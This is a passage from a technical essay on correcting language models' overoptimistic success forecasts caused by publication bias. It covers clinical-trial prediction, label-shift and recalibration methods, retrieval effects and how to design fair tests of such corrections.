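Clinical trials have a public list of attempts, which most fields lack. Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, used 101,145 trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov to train BioBERT, a small language model already trained on biomedical text. The model learned from trials that ended before 2019 and forecast the success of later neuroscience trials.

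The model's average Brier score was 0.185. Using the drug industry's average success rate for each phase of testing gave 0.305, so Doane reports a 40% improvement on standard practice. But a constant forecast equal to the dataset's average for each phase scored 0.192. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having the right average for this dataset, and little came from distinguishing trials that would succeed from those that would fail. In Phase 2, the model did worse than the constant forecast, scoring 0.238 against 0.218. The comparison unfairly favored the constant forecast, however, because its average included the test trials.

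The logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, was 0.742 for the model and 0.575 for the constant, so the constant did better, although Doane's text says the model won on this measure too. The model was probably overconfident in some forecasts that turned out wrong. *DeepImagine* (2026) calls training directly on trial outcomes ineffective, because any past trial differs from a new one in too many ways at once. It instead proposes teaching a model how the result changes when one feature of a trial changes, such as the drug or the number of participants, and reports substantially better predictions.

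The labels are a more basic problem for estimating base rates. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't say whether a trial succeeded, so Doane used labels from another program, which inferred success from publications, news reports and links between trials with about 91% accuracy. Publications and news are filtered sources, so the labels may reintroduce the distortion even though the list of trials was much more complete than the literature. For neuroscience, the labels imply success rates of 63%, 57% and 65% in the three phases, while the industry's figures are 48%, 29% and 51%. A model perfectly calibrated to these labels would, on average, give neuroscience trials in Phase 2 nearly twice the chance of success that the industry estimates.

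## Can forecasts be corrected after training?

People who can't retrain a model can still correct its forecasts. The correction takes one division if they know the selection ratio and the pass-through, but nobody has good estimates of both. Outcomes for about a hundred randomly chosen attempts would usually support a better correction than this formula. Adding information to the prompt has had uneven effects, and adding published papers may bring the bias back.

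### Dividing out the filter

By the definition of the pass-through, the forecast odds equal the true odds multiplied by ρ to the power λ. The correction reverses this:

corrected odds = forecast odds / ρ^λ.

Suppose a model gives an idea a 70% chance of success in a field where ρ is 10. The forecast odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the filter's whole effect reaches the forecast (λ = 1), dividing by 10 leaves odds of 0.23, or a 19% chance. If half of it does (λ = 0.5), the divisor is the square root of 10, about 3.2, and the corrected forecast is 42%. If none of it does (λ = 0), the forecast stays at 70%.

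Uncertainty about ρ adds to the spread. In the table, ρ ranges from 3.4 to 25, the values consistent with a z-curve estimate as imprecise as the one for social priming.

| Pass-through (λ) | ρ = 3.4 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| 1 | 41% | 19% | 9% |

A laboratory would probably run an experiment with a 70% chance of success and might drop one with a 9% chance, so it can't use the formula to decide without better estimates. Someone who needs a single number should average the probabilities. If ρ is 10 and λ seems equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1, the average is 44%.

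The formula makes forecasts worse when the model has already discounted the literature. With a base rate of 20%, a model with no pass-through correctly forecasts 20%, and dividing its odds by 10 turns that into 2.4%. A prompt can cause the same double correction. The strict instruction in SoundnessBench made models' judgments much harsher, so a λ measured under one prompt may be badly wrong under another. The formula also doesn't correct any general optimism, because that part of the error doesn't depend on ρ.

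Overcorrecting isn't always worse than doing nothing. If λ is really 0.5, the uncorrected forecast in the same example is 44%, and a full correction lowers it to 7%. The two errors are equally large in log-odds, but the 7% forecast has a better Brier score across the 1,000 attempts (0.18 versus 0.22). A laboratory that runs any experiment with at least a 15% chance of success might still prefer the 44% forecast, because it would then run the experiments.

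### When one ratio fits every idea

Dividing every forecast by the same number assumes that the filter treats all the ideas alike. For attempts that resemble a particular idea, the odds of success in the record are

true odds × P(recorded | success, idea) / P(recorded | failure, idea).

The last fraction is the same for every idea if the filter depends only on the outcome. It may be roughly the same within a narrow group, such as large trials of one class of drug.

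Suppose instead that ρ is 2 for large studies and 30 for pilot studies, and that the forecast odds are inflated by the full ρ. A model gives a large study a 60% chance of success and a pilot 80%, but their true chances are 43% and 12%. An analyst who divides both odds by 10 gets 13% and 29%. The pilot still ranks higher because dividing all the odds by the same number preserves their order, even when the filter has reversed it.

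### Methods for a changed base rate

A program trained on a sample with the wrong proportions can misjudge how likely each outcome is. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives the example of a study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A program trained on that sample will overestimate the chance of disease in the general population, where most people are healthy.

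An analyst who knows the true rate can correct each forecast by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this rule for medical forecasts. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the old odds are 2.5 and the new odds are 0.25, so the rule, which is the filter correction with λ = 1, divides every forecast's odds by 10.

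Saerens and colleagues also have a method for an unknown success rate, which doesn't require knowing which of the new ideas succeeded. It starts with the training rate as its estimate, adjusts every forecast in the new batch to that rate, uses the average of the adjusted forecasts as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Suppose a program trained on equal numbers of successes and failures forecasts an 80% chance of success for four fifths of the ideas that succeed and one fifth of those that fail, and a 20% chance for the rest. In a new batch where 20% of ideas succeed, 32% of the ideas will get the high forecast, and the average forecast will be 39.2%. The next two estimates are 32.5% and 28.4%, and the estimate eventually settles at 20%.

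Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed and analysed, gets there in one step. The share of high forecasts must satisfy

0.32 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π),

so π is 20%. This works even if the program's probabilities are poorly calibrated, provided that it gives high forecasts to successes and failures at different rates. The analyst needs known outcomes from the old sample to measure those two rates, but none from the new one.

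Both methods can be accurate when their assumptions hold. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on data in which one class made up 10% of cases. The iterative method estimated that share at 14.7%, and the one-step calculation estimated it at 18.1%. Adjusting the forecasts with the iterative estimate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it achieved with the true share.

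### Why filtered text breaks the assumption

These methods assume that successes look the same in both samples, and that failures do too. This assumption holds fairly well for diseases. Pneumonia, for example, causes much the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. The assumption would also hold for published papers if journals chose them by outcome alone, but published failures probably differ from unpublished ones.

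The earlier example with pilot studies shows how badly this can go. Pilots account for 25% of published successes, no published failures and 45% of all attempts. An analyst who uses study size as the predictor in black-box shift estimation has to solve

0.45 = 0.25π + 0 × (1 − π),

which puts the base rate at 180%. The iterative method can't go above 100%, so it settles there. The true rate is 20%.

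Authors also write abstracts after they know the result. A model that has learned to recognize published successes may be relying on wording that reports a success, which a proposal for a new experiment doesn't contain.

Language models also have no known training rate for a new question. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) replaced that rate with the model's average forecast on unlabelled examples. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, after changing the class proportions in five datasets. On posts that people had labelled for hate speech, the iterative method lowered Jev's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on labelled examples before applying the method lowered it to 0.071.

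Starting from the model's own average can leave inflated base rates of success uncorrected. If a model overestimates every idea's chance of success by the same factor in both the reference set and the new batch, its average is the same in both, so the method detects no change to correct. When Iqbal and colleagues kept the class proportions fixed, the method changed Jev's calibration error by less than half a percentage point on the two datasets where that error was largest. On those datasets, starting from the true proportions raised the error above its uncorrected level for every model that hadn't trained on the task.

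The iterative method is sure to find the right rate only if the classifier is already fully calibrated, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends recalibrating first with a separate constant for each class, because a common remedy that only stretches or shrinks the forecasts leaves a systematic bias. But someone who has the outcomes needed to recalibrate may not need the iterative method.

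Adjusting forecasts with the correct base rate doesn't guarantee that they will be calibrated. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined programs that monitor an AI agent's work on a software task and predict whether it will succeed. Cao applied these programs to agents that weren't in their training data and adjusted the predictions using each agent's true success rate. For most pairs of agents, the remaining errors were similar. But predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were still typically 14 points too high, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were 11 points too high.

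### Recalibrating on known outcomes

An analyst who has the outcomes of a random sample of attempts can recalibrate the model's forecasts without ρ or λ, by fitting a curve from the forecasts to the observed success rates. The curve removes consistent optimism from any source, including the filter, hopeful research plans and training for helpfulness.

The simplest version divides the odds of every forecast by one number, chosen so that the average forecast matches the observed success rate. Platt scaling, which helped the frontier models on EDB-Bio, can also correct forecasts that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Isotonic regression assumes only that higher forecasts don't have lower success rates, and merges neighbouring groups of forecasts that break this rule. Suppose equal numbers of ideas get forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, and their success rates are 15%, 10% and 30%. Isotonic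 regression gives the first two groups 12.5% and the third 30%. This flexibility makes it more likely than the other two methods to fit chance variation in a small sample.

Estimating a single shift requires few outcomes. If a model gives all ideas similar forecasts and 20 of 100 randomly chosen attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 13% to 29%. In odds, the top of that interval is 2.7 times the bottom. For ρ, the interval in the table runs from 3.4 to 25, so the top is more than 7 times the bottom, even before any allowance for λ. The 100 attempts must come from a complete record, because an analyst using 100 published results would calibrate the model to 71%.

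Recalibration can't improve a model's ability to distinguish ideas that will succeed from those that will fail. Platt scaling normally preserves the order of the forecasts, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties. If a model gives every idea a 70% chance of success but only 20% succeed, recalibration will change every forecast to 20%. That would help a funder predict how many projects will succeed, but not choose between them.

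### Evidence from zero-shot probabilities

A simple shift works best for a model that ranks cases well but gets the overall level wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports many instances of this pattern. Four models received descriptions of people and other cases from 31 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and social surveys, then answered a multiple-choice question about an unknown feature of each case, without training on the task. There were 316 tasks, including extra questions made from other columns of the data.

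GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5, and a median calibration error of 0.24. A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of an outcome against the forecast, so perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Many curves stayed almost entirely on one side of it. Ren and colleagues counted a curve as consistently too high or too low if it averaged at least 0.2 from the diagonal and never went more than 0.1 past it on the other side. They conclude that models often identify which features matter but give poor estimates of how common the outcome is.

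A single shift works only if the error is constant in log-odds, so a curve that lies entirely on one side of the diagonal may still need a different correction. If the right shift divides the odds by 10, ideas with forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% should succeed 9%, 19% and 47% of the time. If ideas with 50% forecasts succeed 10% of the time and ideas with 90% forecasts succeed only 20% of the time, the analyst needs Platt scaling instead. When high forecasts are too high and low ones too low, the curve crosses the diagonal, and a shift improves one end and worsens the other.

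The results support recalibrating each task separately. Some calibration curves lay above the diagonal and others below it, so one correction for all tasks would have made many forecasts worse. The models are old, and their forecasts were the probabilities they assigned to answer options. Stated probabilities might have had different errors.

Borrowing base rates from a similar population can improve estimates, but it can also make them worse. In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to identify causes of death from interviews with relatives, then reweighted its answers towards the frequency of each cause at other research sites. On a scale where 1 means that the estimated shares of deaths from each cause match the true ones, the average score for adults rose from 0.73 to 0.77. At Pemba in Tanzania, it fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The reweighting couldn't change the order of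 the causes GPT-5 had listed for each death.

### Base rates and reference classes in the prompt

A user can also ask the model to account for the base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about world events. In one prompt, they asked how often similar events had happened before and told the model to start from that frequency. This improved the average Brier score by 0.011, and a prompt to reason in frequencies improved it by 0.014, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which should combine a base rate with new evidence, made the score worse by 0.030.

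Those prompts left the models to find the base rate. A prompt can state it instead, but the model still has to use it. *CogBias* (2026) cites findings that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and that language models did better when the prompt gave rates as counts. "Of the last 100 attempts, 20 succeeded" may therefore work better than "the base rate is 20%". On EDB-Bio, though, stating the rate helped only a little.

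The stated rate must also refer to the right attempts. *DeepImagine* reports that 50.45% of 14,451 recent Phase II and Phase III drug trials missed their main objectives. That suggests a starting estimate of about 50% for a trial's chance of success, though not for a drug candidate's. The figure covers only trials with results in the registry, so if failed trials are less likely to have posted results, 50% is too high even for trials.

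Models have done better with a full reference class, meaning the success rates of a set of comparable attempts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gave models the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tests and asked them to estimate the rate of one missing agent. Each estimate was the average of five simulated experts' answers. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Using the mean success rate of the other agents would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

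The forecasts depended on the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both agents and tests, the correlation between estimated and true rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one test and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. The models needed to know already which agents were stronger, and they may have no comparable knowledge about an untried scientific idea. The reference class was also less biased toward success than most, because benchmarks count an agent's failures as well as its successes. The result shows that models can use a good reference class, but not that they could assemble one from a filtered literature.

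### Retrieved trials and papers

A program can search for comparable attempts and add them to the prompt. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for clinical trials whose results were not yet public, although one model may have seen some of the earlier results in training. For each trial, the program found about 15 similar completed ones and gave the model their results from the registry. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each possible answer, before and after the program added these trials.

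| Question and test period | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the treatment better? Winter 2025 | 71.2% → 71.9% | 68.9% → 69.6% |
| Is the treatment better? Summer 2025 | 73.7% → 73.8% | 73.7% → 74.1% |
| Does the trial meet its goal? Winter 2025 | 77.6% → 78.0% | 80.2% → 81.9% |
| Does the trial meet its goal? Summer 2025 | 58.2% → 55.6% | 57.9% → 62.7% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5's improvement in the last row was statistically significant. When retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, the retrieved trials were usually relevant, but the model had missed an important difference between them and the new trial. In early tests, adding animal and observational studies consistently made predictions worse.

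Balanced accuracy doesn't use probabilities, so registry entries might have improved calibration without raising balanced accuracy. But 15 trials give only a rough base rate. If half of similar trials succeed, 95% of random samples of 15 would have success rates between roughly 25% and 75%.

Retrieving journal papers is riskier, because the search draws on the filtered record again. Chauhan argues that a query built around a hypothesis will resemble abstracts that support the hypothesis more than it resembles reports of null results, which may use different language. In *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) raised a similar concern about systematic reviews, using research on diesel exhaust and bladder cancer as their example. Wen and colleagues found that giving a model only the abstracts of earlier papers biased it towards older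 ideas, and that summaries of the whole papers reduced this bias.

Letting a model search the literature can undo a correction to its base rate. Suppose a corrected model has the right base rate of 20%, and a search retrieves ten papers from a literature where ρ is 10. If the search is twice as likely to return a published success as a published failure, about eight of the ten papers will report success. A model that gives those papers the same weight as its own estimate will raise its forecast to 50%. It should instead count each failure 20 times (10 × 2), which gives 8 successes in 48 attempts, or 17%. Anyone who corrects the final forecast instead has to measure λ with the search switched on.

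Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily uses it up. A search that returned only the early papers would include many supportive experiments and reviews but miss a large preregistered replication from 2016 that found little evidence for the effect. The model might then propose the theory as a promising basis for new work.

Chauhan proposes building databases of null results that AI systems can search. Wang (2026) tested a smaller version in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. One AI agent turns each failed attempt into a short structured record, and another must accept or reject those records before its next experiment. Agents with this memory did better than ordinary research agents while processing less text, and solved some mathematical physics problems that the others couldn't. Wang measured task success but not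 forecast accuracy.

A database that contains only failures could make forecasts too low, because its success rate is zero. Calculating a base rate also requires the number of successes from the same set of attempts. An automated laboratory could supply both counts by logging every experiment when it starts and adding the result when it ends.

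## How can a correction be tested?

Testing a correction requires a set of attempts with both successes and failures recorded. No existing list is complete, so the choice of test data partly determines which base rate the test measures. Some of the results may also have been in the model's training data. When most attempts fail, almost any reduction in the forecasts improves the score, so a good test must distinguish a real correction from simply lowering every forecast.

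### Lists of attempts

| Test data | Attempts listed | What is missing | Base rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registries | Clinical trials that researchers registered | Unregistered trials and results that nobody posted | Success of a trial, not of a drug candidate |
| Survey-experiment archives such as TESS | Every study the programme ran | Proposals that referees turned down | Success of ideas good enough to win funding |
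| Registered Reports | Study plans that a journal accepted | Rejected and withdrawn plans | Success of hypotheses that authors chose to test in this format |
| Multisite replications | Published effects that a team chose to repeat | Ideas that never led to a published effect | Survival of published successes |
| Companies' internal experiments | Every experiment, if staff log it at the start | Ideas that staff screened out | Success of ideas that staff chose to run |

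TESS comes closest to a complete record with known results, but it covers only a few hundred studies in one area of social science. Registries are far larger, but researchers sometimes add or drop outcome measures after registering a trial. This can make a failure look like a success, so a test should use the outcome they registered first. The language-model method in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* costs between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial to check for such changes, and it correctly identified 96.1% of missing outcomes and 97.9% of added ones.

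Replications are the least suitable of the five for estimating how often new ideas work. In the example of 1,000 attempts, a model that gave every idea an 83% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated on replications of the published successes but 63 points too high on new attempts.

Drug companies and AI laboratories probably have the best records, but they rarely release them. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, built a small public substitute at the company Autolab AI. Language models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight machine-learning tasks and then carried them out. The analysis omits only 19 of these, because the run failed or a forecast was unusable. But the researchers had asked for half of the changes to worsen the score, so the success rate is artificial.

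### Results the model already knows

Most lists of attempts are old enough for a model to have read the results. *DeepImagine* warns that earlier clinical trial benchmarks include outcomes that probably appear in training text. Because of the filter, a model is also more likely to have read about the successes than the failures. It could then appear to have corrected for publication bias just by treating unfamiliar trials as probable failures. This wouldn't work on trials that haven't started, because the model can't have read any of their results.

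Wang and colleagues built CT Open to avoid this problem. Their program searches the web, journals and preprint servers for any mention of a trial's results before a cutoff date, and drops the trial if it finds one. As a check, they searched by hand for results from 50 of the remaining trials, which could take two to four hours per trial. They found results for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

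They also deliberately tested a model that might have been trained on the results, Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data ran seven months past the cutoff for the winter questions. Without retrieval, it scored best of three commercial models on four of six measures in the winter set, and worst on four of six in the summer set, which came after its training. A leak or a difference between the two sets of questions could explain the change.

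A simpler check is to ask the model for the outcome directly. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) did this for finance and accounting papers, including some that were not published during the study. The model's answers listed 10.4% of the unpublished papers and 7.4% of the published ones as published or forthcoming, so it was guessing. If the test had covered only published papers, some of those guesses would have looked like recall.

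### Selected test sets

Removing leaks can introduce a new filter. CT Open typically starts with more than 10,000 trials, and its first search keeps only the 2,000 or so for which it finds any results. In the final sets, when a question asked whether the treatment was significantly better, the answer was yes 60–64% of the time. Many of the discarded trials were presumably unfinished, but if sponsors announce successes sooner than failures, that share is too high for trials in general.

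News reports are a worse source of test cases. In *Phase III wins in May span gene therapy, gout, and pancreatic cancer*, Lanier (2026) counted 17 late-stage trials with positive results for May 2026 and one that missed its main goal, so 94% were positive. In *DeepImagine*'s registry sample of Phase II and Phase III trials, about half met their main objectives. A well-calibrated model would look far too pessimistic on a test set drawn from the news.

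*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibrated forecast stays calibrated on a selected subset if the selection depends only on the forecast, or on information that the forecast already takes fully into account. It generally doesn't if the selection uses further information about the outcome. In the paper's example, a Microsoft system estimates whether an advertisement is relevant to a search. Its average calibration error was below 2 percentage points across all candidate advertisements, but about 8 points across those that survived later filtering.

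The average error among the survivors can be split into three parts: error the model already had, a change in the mix of high and low forecasts, and selection among cases with similar forecasts. In one region, these were 0.1, 0.2 and −7.5 points. Nearly all the error came from selection among cases that the model couldn't tell apart, so recalibrating the model on all candidates wouldn't have helped much.

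The same thing can happen in a laboratory. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 ideas a 20% chance of success. Chemists with information the model didn't have pick the 200 they like best, and 70 of those succeed. The model's forecasts now look 15 points too low, but raising them to 35% would badly overstate the chances of the other 800 ideas, of which only 130 would have worked. The test would be fair if the laboratory instead ran every idea to which a calibrated model gave at least a 60% chance.

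Deadlines can also affect which results are counted. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, considers forecasts that something will happen by a certain date. Before that date, the only possible final answer is "yes". Suppose 1,000 ideas each have a 20% chance of working by their deadlines. The deadline has passed for 500 of them, and 100 of those worked. The other 500 still have time left, and 50 of those have worked so far. Counting every settled case gives 150 successes in 550, or 27% instead of 20%.

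Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is known. On the forecasting site Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 events were in this group, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. Clinical trials can produce the opposite error, because sponsors sometimes stop a hopeless trial early.

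The safest procedure is to fix the list of attempts and the deadline before any results arrive, and to account for every attempt. If 90 of 200 trials succeed, 70 fail and 40 have no reported result, the success rate is between 45% and 65%. Dropping the 40 would give 56% and hide that uncertainty.

### Splitting the Brier score

The simplest measure is the average forecast minus the observed success rate. It shows directly whether a model is too optimistic overall, but forecasts that are too high for some ideas and too low for others can cancel out. A test should therefore also sort the attempts into groups with similar forecasts. If group k has n_k of the N attempts, an average forecast f_k and a success rate o_k, and the overall success rate is o, the Brier score is approximately

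Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate and lowers the score. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the test set.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide a complete record for this calculation in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then attempted all 100. Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that had already been solved (the model had listed five of these as open) and five others with faulty wording. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs in Lean.

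| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The average forecast was 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%. From the table, the calibration error is 0.267, resolution is 0.010 and uncertainty is 0.093, which gives a Brier score of 0.350. The reported score is 0.351 because forecasts vary a little within each group. The model ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714, but calibration error made up three quarters of its Brier score.

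The model's choice of problems doesn't explain the error, because a calibrated forecaster that selected problems by forecast alone would still be calibrated on the ones it selected. Filtered text could be the cause, since mathematicians publish few failed proofs, but the result doesn't establish this because a model can also misjudge its own ability for other reasons.

A calibration test can give the wrong answer if it groups attempts by outcome instead of by forecast. Bansal and colleagues plotted the predicted change in a program's score against the actual change and fitted a line. The slope was 0.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and lower for the other four models, so they concluded that models underestimate large changes. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1, because some of what makes a result extreme is unpredictable.

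Calibration depends on the average actual change for each predicted change. The slope of actual change against predicted change is the share of variance explained divided by the slope of predicted change against actual change. This gives 0.49/0.61 = 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and between about 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models. When these models predicted a big change, the real one was usually smaller, so their forecasts were too extreme.

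### Beating blanket pessimism

A correction to the forecasts for the 87 conjectures should have to beat a constant forecast of 10%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.093. Any correction that lowered the forecasts would have improved their score of 0.351. One that cut it to 0.15 would have removed more than half of the loss and still done worse than the constant forecast.

A correction should also have to beat a uniform shift. Dividing the odds of every forecast by 16 brings the average down to the observed success rate and gives a score of about 0.087, calculated from the table. A correction that gave each group its own success rate would score 0.083. The uniform shift therefore achieves nearly all the possible improvement on this test, leaving only about 0.004 for a more elaborate correction to gain.

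The 10% and the 16 come from the same 87 results, so they look better than they would on new attempts. In a real test, the developer should fit both baselines on one random set of attempts and score them on another.

Testing several fields at once leaves more room. In the earlier pooling example, half of all ideas work in one field, where ρ is 2, and 5% work in the other, where ρ is 30. The pooled ratio is 5.1. Suppose a model has absorbed the whole filter and can't distinguish between ideas within a field.

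| Forecast | Brier score, first field | Brier score, second field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected (67% and 61%) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Always 27.5%, the pooled base rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All odds divided by 5.1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Odds divided by each field's own ρ | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Lowering every forecast improves average accuracy across fields but makes the forecasts worse in a lightly filtered field. A test should therefore include a field such as registered economics trials, where ρ may be close to 1 and a good correction would leave the forecasts almost unchanged.

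Small tests can't reliably distinguish good corrections from mediocre ones. The scores of the constant forecast and the uniform shift differ by only 0.006 on the conjectures, with a standard error of about 0.005. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require nearly 500 such problems. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a similar calculation, in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one 24% of the time in a tournament of 50 questions.

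A correction based on an estimated ρ is also an alternative to recalibration on known outcomes, so it would help to know how many outcomes recalibration needs to do as well. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar measure, the number of real observations a conventional algorithm needs to predict as well as a language model. One algorithm needed at least 41 observations to match the model at predicting whether people drink. For smoking, the model had essentially no advantage even over an algorithm trained on a single person. If recalibration needed only 20 outcomes to match a selection model, a funder that knew the outcomes of 100 past projects wouldn't need the selection model.

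### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In the largest public contest of this sort, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams estimated the probability that published claims would replicate. They received the text of each claim, its effect size and p-value where available, and hundreds of earlier replication results for training. The results for the test claims were not yet public. Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts in the first round, and the organisers used each team's best set in their comparisons.

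| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team scored worse than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time. The organisers then released the outcomes for training, and the Center for Open Science reported that every team did better in the second round. Both rounds used claims from SCORE, so the second round tested teams on the same kind of claim they had trained on. The third round used claims from a project on health behaviour. The forecasts still distinguished good claims from bad ones fairly well, but their calibration was worse.

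The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to nine points higher. Anchoring is plausible but can't explain much of the loss. An average forecast that is ten points too high adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, and several teams scored far worse than 0.25. Some of them must have made larger errors on individual claims.

With 41 claims, chance alone could explain the lower replication rate. The 95% margin is about 15 points either way, so the true rate for such claims could be anywhere from about 31% to 62%. A team that knew the long-run rate exactly could still have looked ten points too optimistic. Reporting each team's best set also generally inflates the scores, because a set chosen after the results are in may be the best partly by luck.

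The organisers want future systems to score below 0.20 consistently. If half of all claims replicate, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could reach that score by giving half the claims a 73% chance of replicating and the other half a 27% chance. Such forecasts would help someone decide which papers to trust, but they wouldn't test a correction for missing failures, because every claim in the contest had already been published.

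### Lee's clinical-trial experiments

Lee proposes two experiments that address the distortion more directly. In the first, a researcher would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, show several language models what was known when each trial began, and ask them for its chance of success. Lee expects the models to give high probabilities to trials that failed.

The proposed measures wouldn't show whether a correction recovers a calibrated base rate. AUROC ignores the average level of the forecasts. The other measure is the distribution of forecasts for the failed trials alone. If half of all trials succeed, a calibrated model that can't tell successes from failures gives the failures 50%, which looks like optimism only because we know they failed. The test needs to compare the average forecast for all the trials with their success rate. It also needs trials that finished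 after the models' training, which the plan doesn't require.

The second experiment adds information about related trials to the prompt, under five conditions:

| Condition | Related trials in the prompt | Lee's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Baseline |
| B | Successes only | Worse than A |
| C | Failures only | Worse than D |
| D | Successes and failures | Better than C |
| E | As in D, with the causes of the failures | Best |

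Lee would also vary the number of failures from 10 to 200, again using AUROC as the measure. AUROC wouldn't detect the most likely effect, a shift in all the forecasts, because it depends only on how they are ranked. A prompt full of failures will probably lower every forecast, and one full of successes will probably raise them. In conditions D and E, successful and failed trials should appear in their true proportions, because the model may infer a base rate from the mix.

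Nobody seems to have run either experiment as Lee describes it. More than a year before the proposal, *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on registry trials. CT Open comes closer, since it tested models without extra information, as in condition A, and with about 15 similar completed trials, which resembles condition D. None of its prompts were restricted to successes or to failures, and none gave causes of failure. The prompts asked for probabilities, so Wang and colleagues may already have the forecasts needed to check for optimism, but the published results include only accuracy measures.

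Sacha Schermerhorn, chief executive of the drug company Babylon Biosciences, shares Lee's expectation. In Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*, he says that a model trained on published results will at first be "overly sanguine". Babylon and OpenAI trained a version of o3-mini on scientific literature and findings from 430 trials, and its AUROC on a blinded set of studies rose from 0.65 to 0.84. The article gives no calibration figures, so we can't tell whether the training also corrected the optimism.

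Lee also suggests comparing medical subfields to see whether models make larger errors where publication bias is stronger. This test is close to the regression for λ and has the same difficulty, because fields with strong filters differ from other fields in many other ways.

### Planting a filter

To show that filtered text causes the distortion, researchers would have to control the filter themselves. They could do so with invented fields of research and small models trained from scratch:

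1. Simulate attempts in fields with base rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. Give each attempt features, such as its size and method, that affect its chance of success.
2. Write a short report of each attempt, including its z-value.
3. Filter the reports with a ρ of 1, 3, 10 or 30, keeping the same number of reports in every corpus.
4. Make two versions of each corpus, one of which also contains documents that describe the filter and state its strength.
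5. Train identical models on each version, from five random starting points.
6. Ask every model for the chance that new attempts will succeed, and calculate λ.
7. Apply the corrections, and score them on a complete record of new attempts.

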